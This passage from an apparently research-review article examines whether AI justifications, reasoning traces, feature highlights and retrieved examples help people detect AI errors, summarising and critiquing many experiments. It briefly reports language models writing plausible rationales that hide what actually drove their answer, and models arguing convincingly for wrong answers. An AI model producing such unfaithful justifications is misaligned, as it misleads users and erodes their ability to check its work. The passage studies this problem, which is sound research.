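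Changing the style of the justifications did not reliably help either. Zhu and colleagues had a model rewrite them as numbered steps, in a more professional tone or in simpler language. On grade-school maths, all three rewrites lowered the score for every model tested, and elsewhere the effects were small and mixed. Making the least confident answers sound unsure typically raised the score by less than 0.02. Hedging every answer worked about as well, because the models' confidence often did not indicate which answers were wrong.

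Two methods that added information worked better. For maths, a model compared the solution with alternative solutions and rewrote the justification to point out where they disagreed. This raised the score by 0.02 to 0.08 for all three models tested, but the gain did not carry over to factual questions. For those, a stronger model checked each claim and added a visible note to any that was false or could not be verified, which raised the score by 0.03 to 0.09. The notes do not provide evidence as a source passage does, so a reader who cannot check them has to trust the stronger model instead of the original one.

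Nearly all of these scores come from AI raters, three small commercial language models. To see whether the raters resembled people, Zhu and colleagues asked 19 undergraduates to judge competition-level maths answers, eight with a justification and eight without. The students had passed a screening test and could not use scratch paper or calculators. They were right 83.6% of the time without justifications and 80.9% with them. The gap is about four judgments out of some 150, which is too small to show that justifications made the students less accurate, but the results give no sign that they helped.

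The AI raters agreed with the students only moderately, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On answers without justifications, the raters reached this level only by reasoning before giving a verdict, whereas on answers with justifications they gave a verdict immediately. Part of the fall in caught errors may therefore come from less reasoning rather than from persuasive text.

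The scores also vary within the paper. The finished version of one model, Tulu 3.1, scores 0.839, 0.788 and 0.757 on grade-school maths in three parts of the paper. The broad finding that justifications often fail to expose errors is therefore more reliable than any difference of a few hundredths between scores.

### Design choices that limit what a study can show

The students in Zhu and colleagues' study could judge most answers without help, so a justification could add little. In Schemmer and colleagues' study, participants were right about 55% of the time on a two-way choice before seeing the AI's advice. That is barely better than guessing, so most of them probably could not have recognised a fake review however carefully they looked. Explanations may fail to help in either situation, but for different reasons, and researchers need to measure how well participants do the task unaided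 to tell which reason applies.

Another problem is the lack of a suitable comparison group. Fok and Weld describe studies in which AI explanations made people more accurate than they were alone, but never more accurate than the AI, which was much better at the task. People could have achieved that just by copying the AI. To find out what the explanation added, a study needs a group that sees the AI's answer with no explanation. Measuring what evidence adds also requires a group that sees the same answer and reasons without the evidence. If everyone can open the source documents, comparing different rationales cannot show whether the documents helped.

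Experiments also tend to contain far more AI errors than people would meet in practice. The AI in Schemmer and colleagues' study was 86% accurate, but they selected reviews so that it was wrong on half of those shown. Researchers do this because 16 answers from a 95% accurate AI would contain less than one error on average. But in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), labellers missed 51.1% of targets when targets made up 10% of the items, and a smaller share when targets were more common. That study did not test AI advice, but if people miss rare AI errors in the same way, laboratory experiments overestimate how often people would catch the errors of accurate systems.

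The AI's error rate also affects whether an explanation appears to improve overall accuracy. An explanation that makes people accept more of the AI's answers would look helpful with an AI that is right 90% of the time, because accepting everything scores 90%. The same explanation would look useless with an AI that is wrong half the time, since accepting everything then scores only 50%. The error detection rate is less sensitive to the AI's error rate, which is another reason to report it.

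Finally, most participants have little expertise and little money at stake. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of 22 experiments used lay people or crowdworkers (people who do small online tasks for pay), and seven used a simulated AI. Schemmer and colleagues paid a fixed €5.83 plus 12 cents for each correct decision, so a participant who got all 16 reviews right earned only 96 cents more than one who got half of them right. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) reports that few studies discuss how incentives might affect their results. The larger bonus in Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments showed that incentives can affect results. A checkable explanation may therefore seem to fail only because the participants had no good reason to check it.

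## Written reasons and reasoning traces

A language model usually explains an answer with a few paragraphs of reasons, written either before the answer as part of a reasoning trace or afterwards as a justification. A second model may condense a long trace into a summary. Palod and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not show the raw traces, so users of the main commercial chatbots see what look like summaries.

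### How a model makes a case for a wrong answer

A justification written after the answer starts from that answer. Palod and colleagues produced such justifications by giving a language model, DeepSeek V3, an exam problem and another model's answer, and telling it to explain why the answer was correct. They used the same instruction for right and wrong answers, so DeepSeek V3 had to defend wrong answers too.

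DeepSeek V3 could also argue against right answers. On one problem, the AI correctly gave the value of an integral as π²/4 − 2. When asked why this might be incorrect, DeepSeek V3 wrote that someone might misapply a symmetry rule, and that a wrong sign in one step would give π²/4 + 2, another of the options. A person could make these mistakes, but the solution doesn't contain them. Readers who can do the integral will notice this, but others have to judge mostly by how competent each argument sounds.

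Putting the reasons before the answer does not solve the problem. A model generates text one word or part of a word at a time, based on the text already there, so later steps can follow logically from an early mistake. Palod and colleagues also cite experiments in which the correctness of a trace was only loosely connected to the correctness of its answer. Companies train models to produce responses that satisfy users, and they suspect this training makes justifications even more persuasive.

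In 2020, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations make people more likely to accept an AI's answers, including wrong ones. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* how easily a model could rationalise a mistake. They gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A on the next question and wrote plausible reasons that did not mention the pattern.

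### Exam problems that readers could not solve

Palod and colleagues studied how these texts affect people who cannot check them. They recruited high-school graduates online and gave each eight hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four of which were wrong. Participants earned $3, plus 25 cents each time they judged correctly whether the AI was right.

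One group of 25 people saw only the answer. Four other groups of 25 also saw either R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. Because half of the answers were wrong, the error detection rate is twice the overall accuracy, minus the share of right answers that people accepted.

| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Error detection rate | Overall accuracy |
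|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 47% | 54% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 42% | 58% |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 45% | 60% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 48% | 56% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 53% | 60% |

The figures in a separate table in the paper differ by about one percentage point, and there the trace group has the same figure as the group that saw only the answer.

When people saw only an argument for the answer, they accepted more answers, both right and wrong, and caught fewer errors than with no explanation. Their error detection rate was highest when they saw arguments for and against the answer, and Palod and colleagues conclude that only this format helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

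Their own numbers do not support "only". People who saw both arguments accepted 68% of right answers and 47% of wrong ones, while people who saw the trace accepted 76% and 55%. The gap was 21 points in both groups, compared with eight points for people who saw only the answer. By this measure the trace helped as much as the two arguments did, but its readers accepted more answers, both right and wrong.

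Whether the trace or both arguments work better depends on how often the AI is wrong. If the same rates held for an AI that was right nine times out of ten, readers of the trace would judge 73% of answers correctly and readers of both arguments 66%. Both arguments would still be better for catching errors.

In Palod and colleagues' results, the share of accepted answers that were wrong was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw no explanation. It was 41.9% with the trace and 43.9% with the one-sided argument. Both therefore reduced "false trust" as the paper defines it, although the paper also says they increased it. Palod and colleagues attribute the high figure among people who saw no explanation to participants' limited knowledge, which is plausible.

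The differences between groups may also be due to chance. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the six-point lead for two-sided arguments has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. The true margin is wider, because each person made four of those judgments. Palod and colleagues report no significance tests. The results are consistent with two-sided arguments having a useful effect or no effect.

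Participants' ratings show more clearly how a trace can mislead. After judging each answer, people said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached it. They found the trace helpful in 56.5% of cases, the lowest share of any format. They found the one-sided argument helpful most often, in 83.0% of cases, even though a different model wrote it after the answer was given.

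When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 89% of the right answers and 84% of the wrong ones, so they could barely tell the two apart. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 53% of the right answers and 22% of the wrong ones. These rates are calculated from the paper's percentages. An unhelpful trace seems to have been a useful warning that the answer might be wrong, but a helpful one was hardly any evidence that it was right. This is somewhat uncertain because people rated the trace after judging the answer, and those who had just rejected an answer may have rated its trace lower as a result.

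Results also varied with prior knowledge. On problems that participants said they could answer immediately, accuracy was 80.0% with the answer alone and 61.5% with two-sided arguments. On problems they said they could not solve, it was 46.7% with the answer alone, 56.7% with two-sided arguments and 58.9% with the trace. These subgroups are even smaller, but nothing in the results suggests that two-sided arguments are best for the people who depend most on the explanation.

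### Screening proposals for MIT Solve

Many organisations want AI help with judgments that, unlike exam problems, have no known answers. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment on such judgments at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. In the experiment, 228 people screened 48 real proposals about health equity and made 3,002 decisions to pass or reject them. They worked without AI, with only a recommendation from a language model, or with a recommendation and written reasons.

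Lane, Boussioux and colleagues describe the procedure in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, an earlier version of the paper. A proposal had to meet five criteria. MIT Solve's staff regarded three as factual: whether the project had at least a prototype, addressed the challenge and used technology. They regarded the other two as matters of opinion: whether the application was complete and intelligible, and whether it was good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time.

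GPT-4 assessed each criterion separately, using examples from the previous year's decisions as a guide. It wrote out its reasoning, then a short explanation, then a percentage for how likely the proposal was to meet the criterion. Because it produced all this in one pass, the reasoning influenced the score that followed, and a second run could have given a different score and different reasons. The researchers set the pass mark at 75%, partly because MIT Solve wanted to screen out more than half of all submissions. They call this threshold somewhat arbitrary. GPT-4 passed 20 of the 48 proposals.

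Each screener worked under two of the three conditions. Screeners could always open the full application, but a timer limited them to two and a half minutes per proposal. The reasons ran to about 200 words for each of the five criteria. Few people could read all of that in the time allowed, let alone compare it with the application.

| | No AI | Recommendation only | Recommendation and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
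| Agreed with the AI overall | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Agreed when the AI rejected a proposal | 38% | about 60% | 65% |
| Agreed when the AI passed a proposal | 78% | 88% | 88% |

The column for people who worked without AI shows how often they agreed with GPT-4's verdicts without seeing them. Most of the change in agreement came from the recommendation alone. Adding reasons raised agreement by about five points when GPT-4 rejected a proposal and made no difference when it passed one.

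The effect of the reasons also depended on the criterion. When GPT-4 rejected a proposal on a matter of opinion, which the application could not settle, screeners followed it 12 percentage points more often with reasons than without. Reasons made no clear difference when it rejected a proposal on factual grounds. Experts and non-experts behaved alike.

Records of mouse clicks suggest the same thing. When GPT-4 rejected a proposal on factual grounds, screeners who clicked more were more likely to overrule the rejection, especially if they also saw GPT-4's reasons. A screener given a claim such as "there is no prototype" knows what to look for in the application. But screeners who already disagreed with GPT-4 may have clicked more to find support for their view, so the clicks do not prove that checking changed anyone's mind.

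Lane and colleagues used expert opinion to judge whether screeners were right. Four human experts provided the benchmark, according to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an article by the technology company Okoone. An "error" in this experiment is therefore a disagreement with a small panel, and nobody knows which of the rejected projects would have succeeded.

By that standard, Lane and colleagues found in 2025 that screeners made better decisions with AI recommendations than without them, but that adding reasons brought no further improvement. In a newer version of the study, *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, Wright (2026) reports that only recommendations without reasons improved decisions. Screeners who were given reasons overruled mistaken recommendations less often and rejected more proposals that the panel would have advanced. They also passed fewer that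 the panel would have rejected, as Okoone notes, so an organisation more worried about weak projects than missed opportunities might still choose to provide reasons.

Wright describes all 228 participants as experienced evaluators, but the earlier version lists 72 experts and 156 others, 113 of whom were undergraduates on a business course. The mixture matters less than it might have because the experts followed the AI's opinions as readily as the others did.

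### Persuasive wording and wrong reasons

In May 2026, Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues varied how persuasive an AI's narratives were to test whether people would accept fewer wrong answers when the narratives were less persuasive. According to ScienceToStartup, a site that lists research papers, the narratives made people rely more on the AI, both when it was right and when it was wrong, but none meaningfully changed accuracy compared with the AI's prediction alone.

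In exploratory analyses, the more persuasive narratives may also have worsened response times and made people less able to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. The main result, that toning down the language did not turn a narrative into a useful check, is more informative because exploratory analyses can turn up patterns by chance.

Reasons can also do harm when the answer is right. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, asked 160 people to classify buildings by architectural style. Some had no help, while others had an AI's advice alone, with correct explanations, or with incorrect ones. The researchers focused mainly on incorrect explanations for correct advice, such as the right style with a false account of how to recognise it.

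People who had seen incorrect explanations did worse during the task, even though the AI's answers were correct. Presumably some of them underrelied on the AI, rejecting good advice because the reasons looked wrong. People who had seen these explanations also learned false rules from them. They did worse when they later had to classify buildings without the AI, and they gave poorer accounts of how to tell the styles apart.

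This experiment suggests a way people could get worse at catching wrong answers, though it did not measure how well they catch them. Someone who has picked up a false rule may use it to judge the AI's next answer. Newcomers to a subject are probably most at risk. Spitzer and colleagues cite an earlier bird-identification study in which incorrect explanations deceived people who knew nothing about the subject.

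### Law-school questions: the main counterexample

The best result for written reasons comes from *The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). Eighty university students, in four groups of 20, each answered ten logical-reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Each question had four options, and the AI was right on six of the ten. Students earned money for each correct answer.

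| What students saw with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Recovered when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Rationale written by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Rationale written by experts | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| AI's stated probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

With ChatGPT-5's rationales, students agreed with the AI more often when it was right and recovered more often when it was wrong, meaning that they rejected its answer and chose the right one. Rationales that only persuaded students to trust the AI would not have increased recovery. Students' accuracy also rose well above the AI's own 60%, but the study had no group without AI, so it cannot strictly establish complementary performance.

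About two thirds of the 24-point gain in accuracy came from questions the AI got right. The gain on questions it got wrong was still substantial, at 38 recoveries out of 80 instead of 22. Chance would seldom produce such a difference among 80 independent judgments, but these came from 20 students who each answered the same four questions, so one unusually obvious mistake by the AI could account for much of the improvement. The paper also reports identical test statistics for recovery and accuracy, which are different measures, so it is unclear how strongly its own analysis supports the gain in recovery.

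Recovery is also stricter than the error detection rate, because it leaves out students who rejected the AI's answer but picked another wrong one. The rationales may have helped students notice mistakes, find the right option once they had doubts, or both.

The theory of verification offers a natural explanation for the result. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a careful reader can check a rationale against the question. Suppose a passage argues that speed cameras made a town safer because accidents fell after their installation, and students must pick the fact that would weaken this argument. The AI picks "the cameras were expensive" and writes that the high cost casts doubt on their success. A reader can see that the cost has nothing to do with why accidents fell. On this view, the rationales were evidence-bearing for these students, much as the worked triangle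 problem is for anyone who knows Pythagoras' theorem.

Another possible explanation is that the students benefited more from comments on all four options than from an argument for one of them. Cohen and colleagues' prompt asked ChatGPT-5 for one or two sentences on every option. In the example of the cameras, it might have added that another option "says accidents had been falling for years before the cameras arrived". That remark would point to the right answer even if the reader saw nothing wrong with the AI's argument for its own choice.

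Self-contained logic alone is not enough. The expert rationales came from Bansal and colleagues' law-school experiment, in which people achieved complementary performance even without them. In the new study, the same texts raised recovery by about nine points, less than half the gain from ChatGPT-5's rationales. Even with ChatGPT-5's rationales, the law-school group failed to recover from more than half of the AI's errors. Mathematics is self-contained too, yet undergraduates in Zhu and colleagues' study judged competition problems no better with written justifications than without.

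### The same paper's visual puzzles

Cohen and colleagues found no such benefit on visual puzzles, in which the solver picks the missing panel of a three-by-three grid of shapes from eight options. These puzzles are also self-contained, since all the information is in the picture.

In one experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, which was either written reasons or a heatmap. They could change their answer each time. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer. After the explanation, accuracy was 48.8%, but their confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale. When the AI was wrong, students were right 33.7% of the time both before and after they saw the explanation.

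In a second experiment, researchers divided 100 students into five groups. Those who worked alone were right on 24.6% of the puzzles, those who saw the AI's answer on 53.5%, and those who also read its reasons on 57.0%. The AI was right on 60%. Students who read the reasons recovered from only 16.2% of the AI's errors, the lowest rate of any group, while students who saw its probability for each option recovered from 37.5%. These differences in recovery were not statistically significant. The researchers chose the puzzles separately for each form of AI help, so some groups may have had harder ones.

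One likely reason for the contrast is that the puzzle explanations took more effort to check. Readers can compare a sentence about a written argument directly with the argument. To check a sentence such as "the number of triangles increases by one in each row", they must return to the picture and count, then work out which of eight panels fits. The written reasons may also have been worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which produced them, had trouble counting the shapes in some puzzles, and the researchers had to add the counts to its instructions.

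Cohen and colleagues accept that they cannot tell which difference mattered. The two tasks used different models, and the puzzle prompt asked for three or four lines supporting the best option, whereas the law-school prompt asked about every option. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving one group of law students only reasons for the AI's choice and another group comments on all four options. If recovery improved equally in both groups, the students were probably finding flaws in the AI's argument. If it improved only in the second group, they were using the AI's text to compare the options.

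## Highlighted features and retrieved examples

Some explanations contain no argument. Feature highlighting only marks parts of the input, and example retrieval shows past cases that resemble the current one. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* that most early experiments on AI-advised decisions tested highlighting and few tested examples. Examples are closer to being evidence than highlights are, but they help only under some conditions.

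### A weight for every feature

Highlighting is easiest to follow in a linear model, which adds up points. Suppose a model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. It starts at −1.0, adds 0.1 for each weekly working hour above 40, adds 1.5 for a university degree and subtracts 0.8 for anyone under 30. A total above zero means "more than $50,000". For a 27-year-old graduate who works 50 hours a week:

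score = −1.0 + 1.0 + 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7

The model predicts a high income, and the explanation is a bar chart with the degree at +1.5, the hours at +1.0 and the age at −0.8. For text, the software shades words, and for images it produces a heatmap.

These bars show exactly what influenced the prediction, but not whether it is right. Suppose two people have the same degree, hours and age, but one earns $80,000 and the other $35,000. Both get the same prediction and the same bars, although the prediction is right for only one of them. To judge whether a prediction is right, users have to rely on their own knowledge.

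Most models are not linear, so the weights are usually approximations. LIME, a common method, fits a simple linear model to the complex model's behaviour around one case and uses the simple model's weights as the explanation. The explanation may not be faithful to the complex model, and people can't reliably tell by looking at it. If a heatmap covers the main object in a photo, people tend to conclude that the network recognised the object, but *AttributionLab* (2023) warns that the network may have used something else.

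### The nearest labelled cases

Example retrieval needs a collection of cases with known answers, usually the ones the model learned from. The system turns every case into a list of numbers, measures the distance between the new case and each old one, and shows the closest few. The user can compare these with the new case and see whether their known answers agree with the AI's answer. If the display also shows the AI's answers for the old cases, the user can see whether the AI tends to be right about cases like this one.

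The labels come from outside the model, for example from census records, and the user would not otherwise have them. Such information could help even an ideal reasoner, by Guo and colleagues' argument. But the labels describe other cases, and two similar people can have very different incomes.

### A direct comparison

Chen and colleagues tested both formats on 26 people, most of whom had worked with machine learning. Half judged from census profiles whether a person earned more than $50,000. The other half read short online biographies and chose the person's profession from five options. Everyone first answered 16 questions alone, then answered them again with the AI's predictions while thinking aloud. Eight questions came with LIME weights, and eight came with the two nearest labelled cases and the AI's predictions for them. The AI was right on ten of the 16 questions.

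| | Income: overall accuracy | Income: accuracy when the AI was wrong | Biographies: overall accuracy | Biographies: accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 61.1% | 41% | 60.0% | 47% |
| AI and highlights | 60.6% | 18% | 64.4% | 23% |
| AI and examples | 71.1% | 38% | 71.2% | 49% |

The figures for wrong answers are calculated from the paper's breakdown of individual decisions. With examples, people did better than they did alone and better than the AI, which is called complementary performance. The improvement came from the cases the AI got right. When the AI was wrong, people were no more accurate than they had been without it, and at most slightly less accurate.

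When people saw highlights, their accuracy on cases the AI got wrong fell by half. Chen and colleagues attribute this drop to the highlights, but nobody in the experiment saw the AI's prediction without an explanation, so the prediction alone may have caused it. The comparison between highlights and examples is sounder because both came with a prediction, but it is small. Each accuracy figure for these cases with AI help comes from 39 decisions by 13 people, and Chen and colleagues call their statistical analysis exploratory.

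The think-aloud recordings suggest how highlights can interfere with people's judgment. One participant scanned the coloured words instead of reading the biography. Others disputed individual weights. When a participant's first answer and the AI's were both right, the participant switched to a wrong answer in six of 95 cases after seeing highlights, and never after seeing examples. Those who switched did so mostly because they disagreed with some detail of the explanation.

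People sometimes learned what to look for from the examples. One participant correctly rejected the AI's label of "teacher" after noticing that the biography mentioned the same sort of sophisticated art venues as the two retrieved biographies, both about professors. But people did not always prefer the format that helped them more. Eleven of the 26 preferred highlights, and seven of those eleven had done better with examples.

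*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) reused the income task to test whether AI models could stand in for human participants. It does not add a new human comparison.

### Can similar cases verify an answer?

Fok and Weld classify nearest neighbours as explanations that do not enable verification in their table of earlier experiments. Chen and colleagues' data give this classification some support. A participant who copied the nearest neighbour's label would have been right 63% of the time on incomes and 60% on biographies, about as often as people working unaided.

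However, the display also showed how the AI had done on the two similar cases, which was sometimes much more informative. The next table combines both tasks.

| AI's predictions for the two examples | Decisions where the AI's answer was right | Decisions where the AI's answer was wrong | Wrong answers that people corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 93 | 33 | 9 of 33 |
| One right, one wrong | 37 | 22 | 5 of 22 |
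| Both wrong | 0 | 23 | 20 of 23 |

When the AI had been wrong about both examples, it was always wrong about the new case too, and people nearly always corrected it. Correct predictions on both examples were only weak evidence that the AI was right about the new case. They appeared with 72% of right answers and 42% of wrong ones, which multiplies the odds that the AI is right by about 1.7. A mixed record didn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, since it appeared with 28% of each. These percentages come from repeated views of a small set of questions, so a larger sample would surely include some cases where the AI was wrong about both examples but right about the new case.

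A yes-or-no classification hides this variation. Fok and Weld are right that a similar case cannot show whether an answer is correct the way a drawn path shows whether a maze has a way out. But in about three in ten of the AI's errors, the examples gave people a strong, easily visible reason to reject the answer, and people used it. In the rest, the examples did little to expose the mistake.

Much therefore depends on which examples the designer chooses. An earlier experiment by Wang and Yin found that examples did worse than highlights at promoting appropriate reliance. Chen and colleagues note that that experiment showed only cases the AI had predicted correctly, always one from the predicted class and one from another. The display therefore never showed users a similar case where the AI had failed. This is a plausible reason for the conflicting results, but Chen and colleagues did not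 test it by changing only the selection of examples.

### Photographs of dogs, birds and everyday things

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, showed 320 lay people photographs with an AI's label and its stated confidence, and asked them to accept or reject the label. Some people also saw a heatmap. Others saw the three most similar training images from the category the AI had chosen. The labels of these examples therefore always matched the AI's answer, so these people could judge only whether the photo looked like the examples.

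One set of photographs came from ImageNet, a collection that covers 1,000 varied categories, and the other showed 120 breeds of dog. These are the results for unaltered photos:

| What people saw with the label and confidence | ImageNet: right answers accepted | ImageNet: errors caught | Dogs: right answers accepted | Dogs: errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 85.6% | 60.8% | 75.1% | 41.7% |
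| Heatmap (GradCAM method) | 89.1% | 59.4% | 77.9% | 39.5% |
| Heatmap (Extremal Perturbation method) | 86.7% | 60.3% | 79.0% | 32.5% |
| Heatmap that ignored the AI | 83.8% | 60.4% | 71.2% | 46.2% |
| Three similar images | 89.3% | 63.3% | 79.6% | 33.0% |

On the varied photos, similar images gave the highest error detection rate, but it was only 2.5 points higher than with no explanation, a difference that could be due to chance. On the dog photos, similar images lowered the rate by almost nine points. Most people can see that a bee-eater lacks a lorikeet's blue and orange plumage, but far fewer can tell a Gordon setter from a mountain dog, so three pictures of the wrong breed seem to confirm the wrong answer.

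The benefit of similar images may also look smaller in this study than it would elsewhere. Before each question, every participant saw a definition of the predicted category and three sample images from it. The group with no explanation therefore already had examples to compare with the photo.

The fourth row casts doubt on the idea that heatmaps work by revealing the AI's reasoning. A separate program made those heatmaps by marking the most prominent object in the photo, without using the classifier. People who saw them caught as many errors on ImageNet as people with genuine heatmaps, and more on dogs, partly because they rejected more answers overall. Standard automatic scores for heatmaps, which measure how well the coloured area overlaps the object, also had little relation to how accurately people judged the labels.

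On the dog photos, overall accuracy hid the missed errors. Nguyen and colleagues estimated how accurate people would be on a realistic mix of photos, most of which the AI labels correctly. People who saw similar images had the highest estimated accuracy, at 82.9%, even though they caught fewer errors than people who saw no explanation.

*Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) reports a follow-up experiment that changed how the examples looked. It tested 355 people on photographs of 200 bird species. One version showed up to five similar images from the predicted species. Another divided each photo into 49 patches, matched patches in the new photo with patches in the example photos, and drew boxes around the five best-matching pairs.

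People with no explanation rejected 41.2% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 33.2% for those who saw plain similar images and 53.5% for those who saw the boxes. But people who saw the boxes also accepted fewer right answers, 86.0% compared with 89.9% for people with no explanation. With plain similar images, the acceptance rate for right answers works out at about 96%, so these images mainly made people more likely to accept the AI's answers, right or wrong.

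Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen suggest that plain neighbours look convincing because the system selects them for their overall resemblance to the photo, whether or not the label is right. The boxes direct attention to details to compare, and a box around a patch of background is a reason for doubt. However, each classifier had its own photos and answers, so the groups did not all face the same errors. A closer comparison still used patches to choose the neighbours but hid the boxes. Overall accuracy was 65.7% without the boxes and 69.7% with them.

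The boxes did not help people with familiar subjects. When the same researchers ran the test on ImageNet photos, people who saw no explanation were right 81.6% of the time, and every group that saw examples was right less often.

### How examples mislead

A model may judge examples similar for reasons that have little to do with the question. In one illustration from the 2022 paper, a classifier labels a photo of an ibex, a wild goat, as a parachute. The ibex stands against a blue sky with clouds, as do many of the parachutes in the training images. The retrieved photos share this background with the new one.

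The same thing can happen with tables of facts. Suppose a system records age in years and each occupation as a separate column containing 0 or 1, and measures straight-line distance. A 45-year-old surgeon and a 45-year-old cashier differ by one unit in each of two columns, so the distance between them is √2, or about 1.4. The distance between the same surgeon and a 48-year-old surgeon is 3. If everything else is equal, the system will offer the cashier as the better guide to the surgeon's income. Designers can rescale the columns, but they then have to decide how many years of age should count as much as a difference in occupation.

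Labels can also be wrong. In the 2021 experiment, the researchers reviewed medium-difficulty photos that people had misjudged when shown similar images to help them, and considered the official ImageNet label debatable in about 63% of these photos. Mislabelled examples can lead a careful user to reject a right answer, or to accept a wrong one because an earlier labeller made the same mistake.

Finally, the few examples on the screen may not be typical. The two nearest neighbours may share a label even when the next twenty are evenly divided. For an unusual case, even the nearest example may be far away, and a display without distances doesn't show this. Showing examples only from the predicted category is a more serious problem, because it leaves out any that would support a different answer.

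### When highlights help

Highlights may help people reject an AI's errors in decisions they could easily make themselves. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) asked 200 people to guess professions from biographies, with or without LIME highlights on the AI's answers. The analysis used 14 biographies that the AI had misclassified. In a pre-study, the most common human answer to each differed from the AI's.

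To measure difficulty, the researchers looked at how far people agreed when they had no AI. If *a* is the share who chose the most popular of the five professions, then:

difficulty = 1 − (*a* − 0.2) / 0.8

The score is 0 if everyone chooses the same profession and 1 if the answers are evenly spread. Agreement of 84% gives a score of 0.2, which counted as easy, and 52% gives 0.6, which counted as hard.

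On easy biographies, people who saw highlights accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers than people who saw only the prediction. This advantage shrank as the biographies got harder, and on the hardest ones people with highlights accepted slightly more wrong answers. The pattern was statistically significant for acceptance (*p* = 0.039) but not for accuracy (*p* = 0.118), so the evidence is moderate at best. Even on easy biographies, people with highlights gave the AI's wrong answer more often than people who worked without AI.

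This result is compatible with the maze experiments, where the highlighted path helped most on hard mazes, because the two tasks are hard for different reasons. A hard maze takes more effort but still has one clear solution, which the path makes easy to check. A hard biography is no longer than an easy one, but it fits two or three professions about equally well, and shaded words do not resolve the doubt. Zhang and colleagues conclude that highlights are better suited to large numbers of easy decisions, such as clear-cut content moderation, than to difficult diagnoses.

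### A highlight in the wrong place

A highlight should be most useful when it is plainly absurd, as in Fok and Weld's example of a cancer detector that highlights an artefact outside the lung. The nearest experimental test, published in *JAMA* in 2023 by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan, had discouraging results. As HealthDay (2023) reports, clinicians read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and rated how likely each of three conditions was to be the cause: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Two of the nine descriptions came without AI, to establish a baseline.

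According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that their baseline accuracy was about 73%. Healthcare Dive reports that a standard model raised accuracy from that baseline by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with image explanations, while a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. Adding explanations to the biased model recovered only 2.3 of those points, a difference that could be due to chance.

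According to the University of Michigan, the explanations made the bias visible by marking irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Jabbour thinks clinicians have to understand what an explanation means before they can use it. A coloured patch over bone may also look less absurd than one outside the body, so this experiment does not rule out that more obviously wrong highlights help. But it shows that professionals can still rely on a model when a highlight marks its flaw.

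The medical evidence on heatmaps is mixed. They helped experts in the factory and radiology experiment described earlier, but another study, which the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates as having a low risk of bias, found no clear gain. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans and were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's predictions and 88.5% when a heatmap was added. The improvement from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant, and it is unclear from these overall figures whether the heatmap helped the neurosurgeons catch any of the AI's mistakes.

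### Guessing car prices

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to judge whether each of twelve cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants made a first guess, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. About half also saw a chart of feature weights from SHAP, a method that varies a case's features and records how the output changes. The model was 98% accurate in testing, so the researchers altered some of its inputs until it was wrong on half the cars.

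Matschak and colleagues counted harmful switches, in which someone abandoned a correct first guess for the AI's wrong answer. People who found the AI more transparent also trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with more harmful switches. After the researchers accounted for those attitudes, perceived transparency was associated with fewer harmful switches. They conclude that explanations have two opposing effects, sharpening scrutiny and encouraging deference.

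Their conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. The researchers assigned the SHAP charts at random, but they measured transparency, trust and responsibility with a questionnaire after the task. People may have rated the AI more highly because they had just followed its advice. The randomized comparison shows a much weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.105 between seeing the charts and making harmful switches, or roughly 0.3 extra harmful switches per person over twelve cars. With 200 participants, a difference of that size could be chance. Seeing the charts was even less correlated with helpful switches, in which people gave up a wrong guess for the AI's right answer.

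## Counterfactuals the user can test

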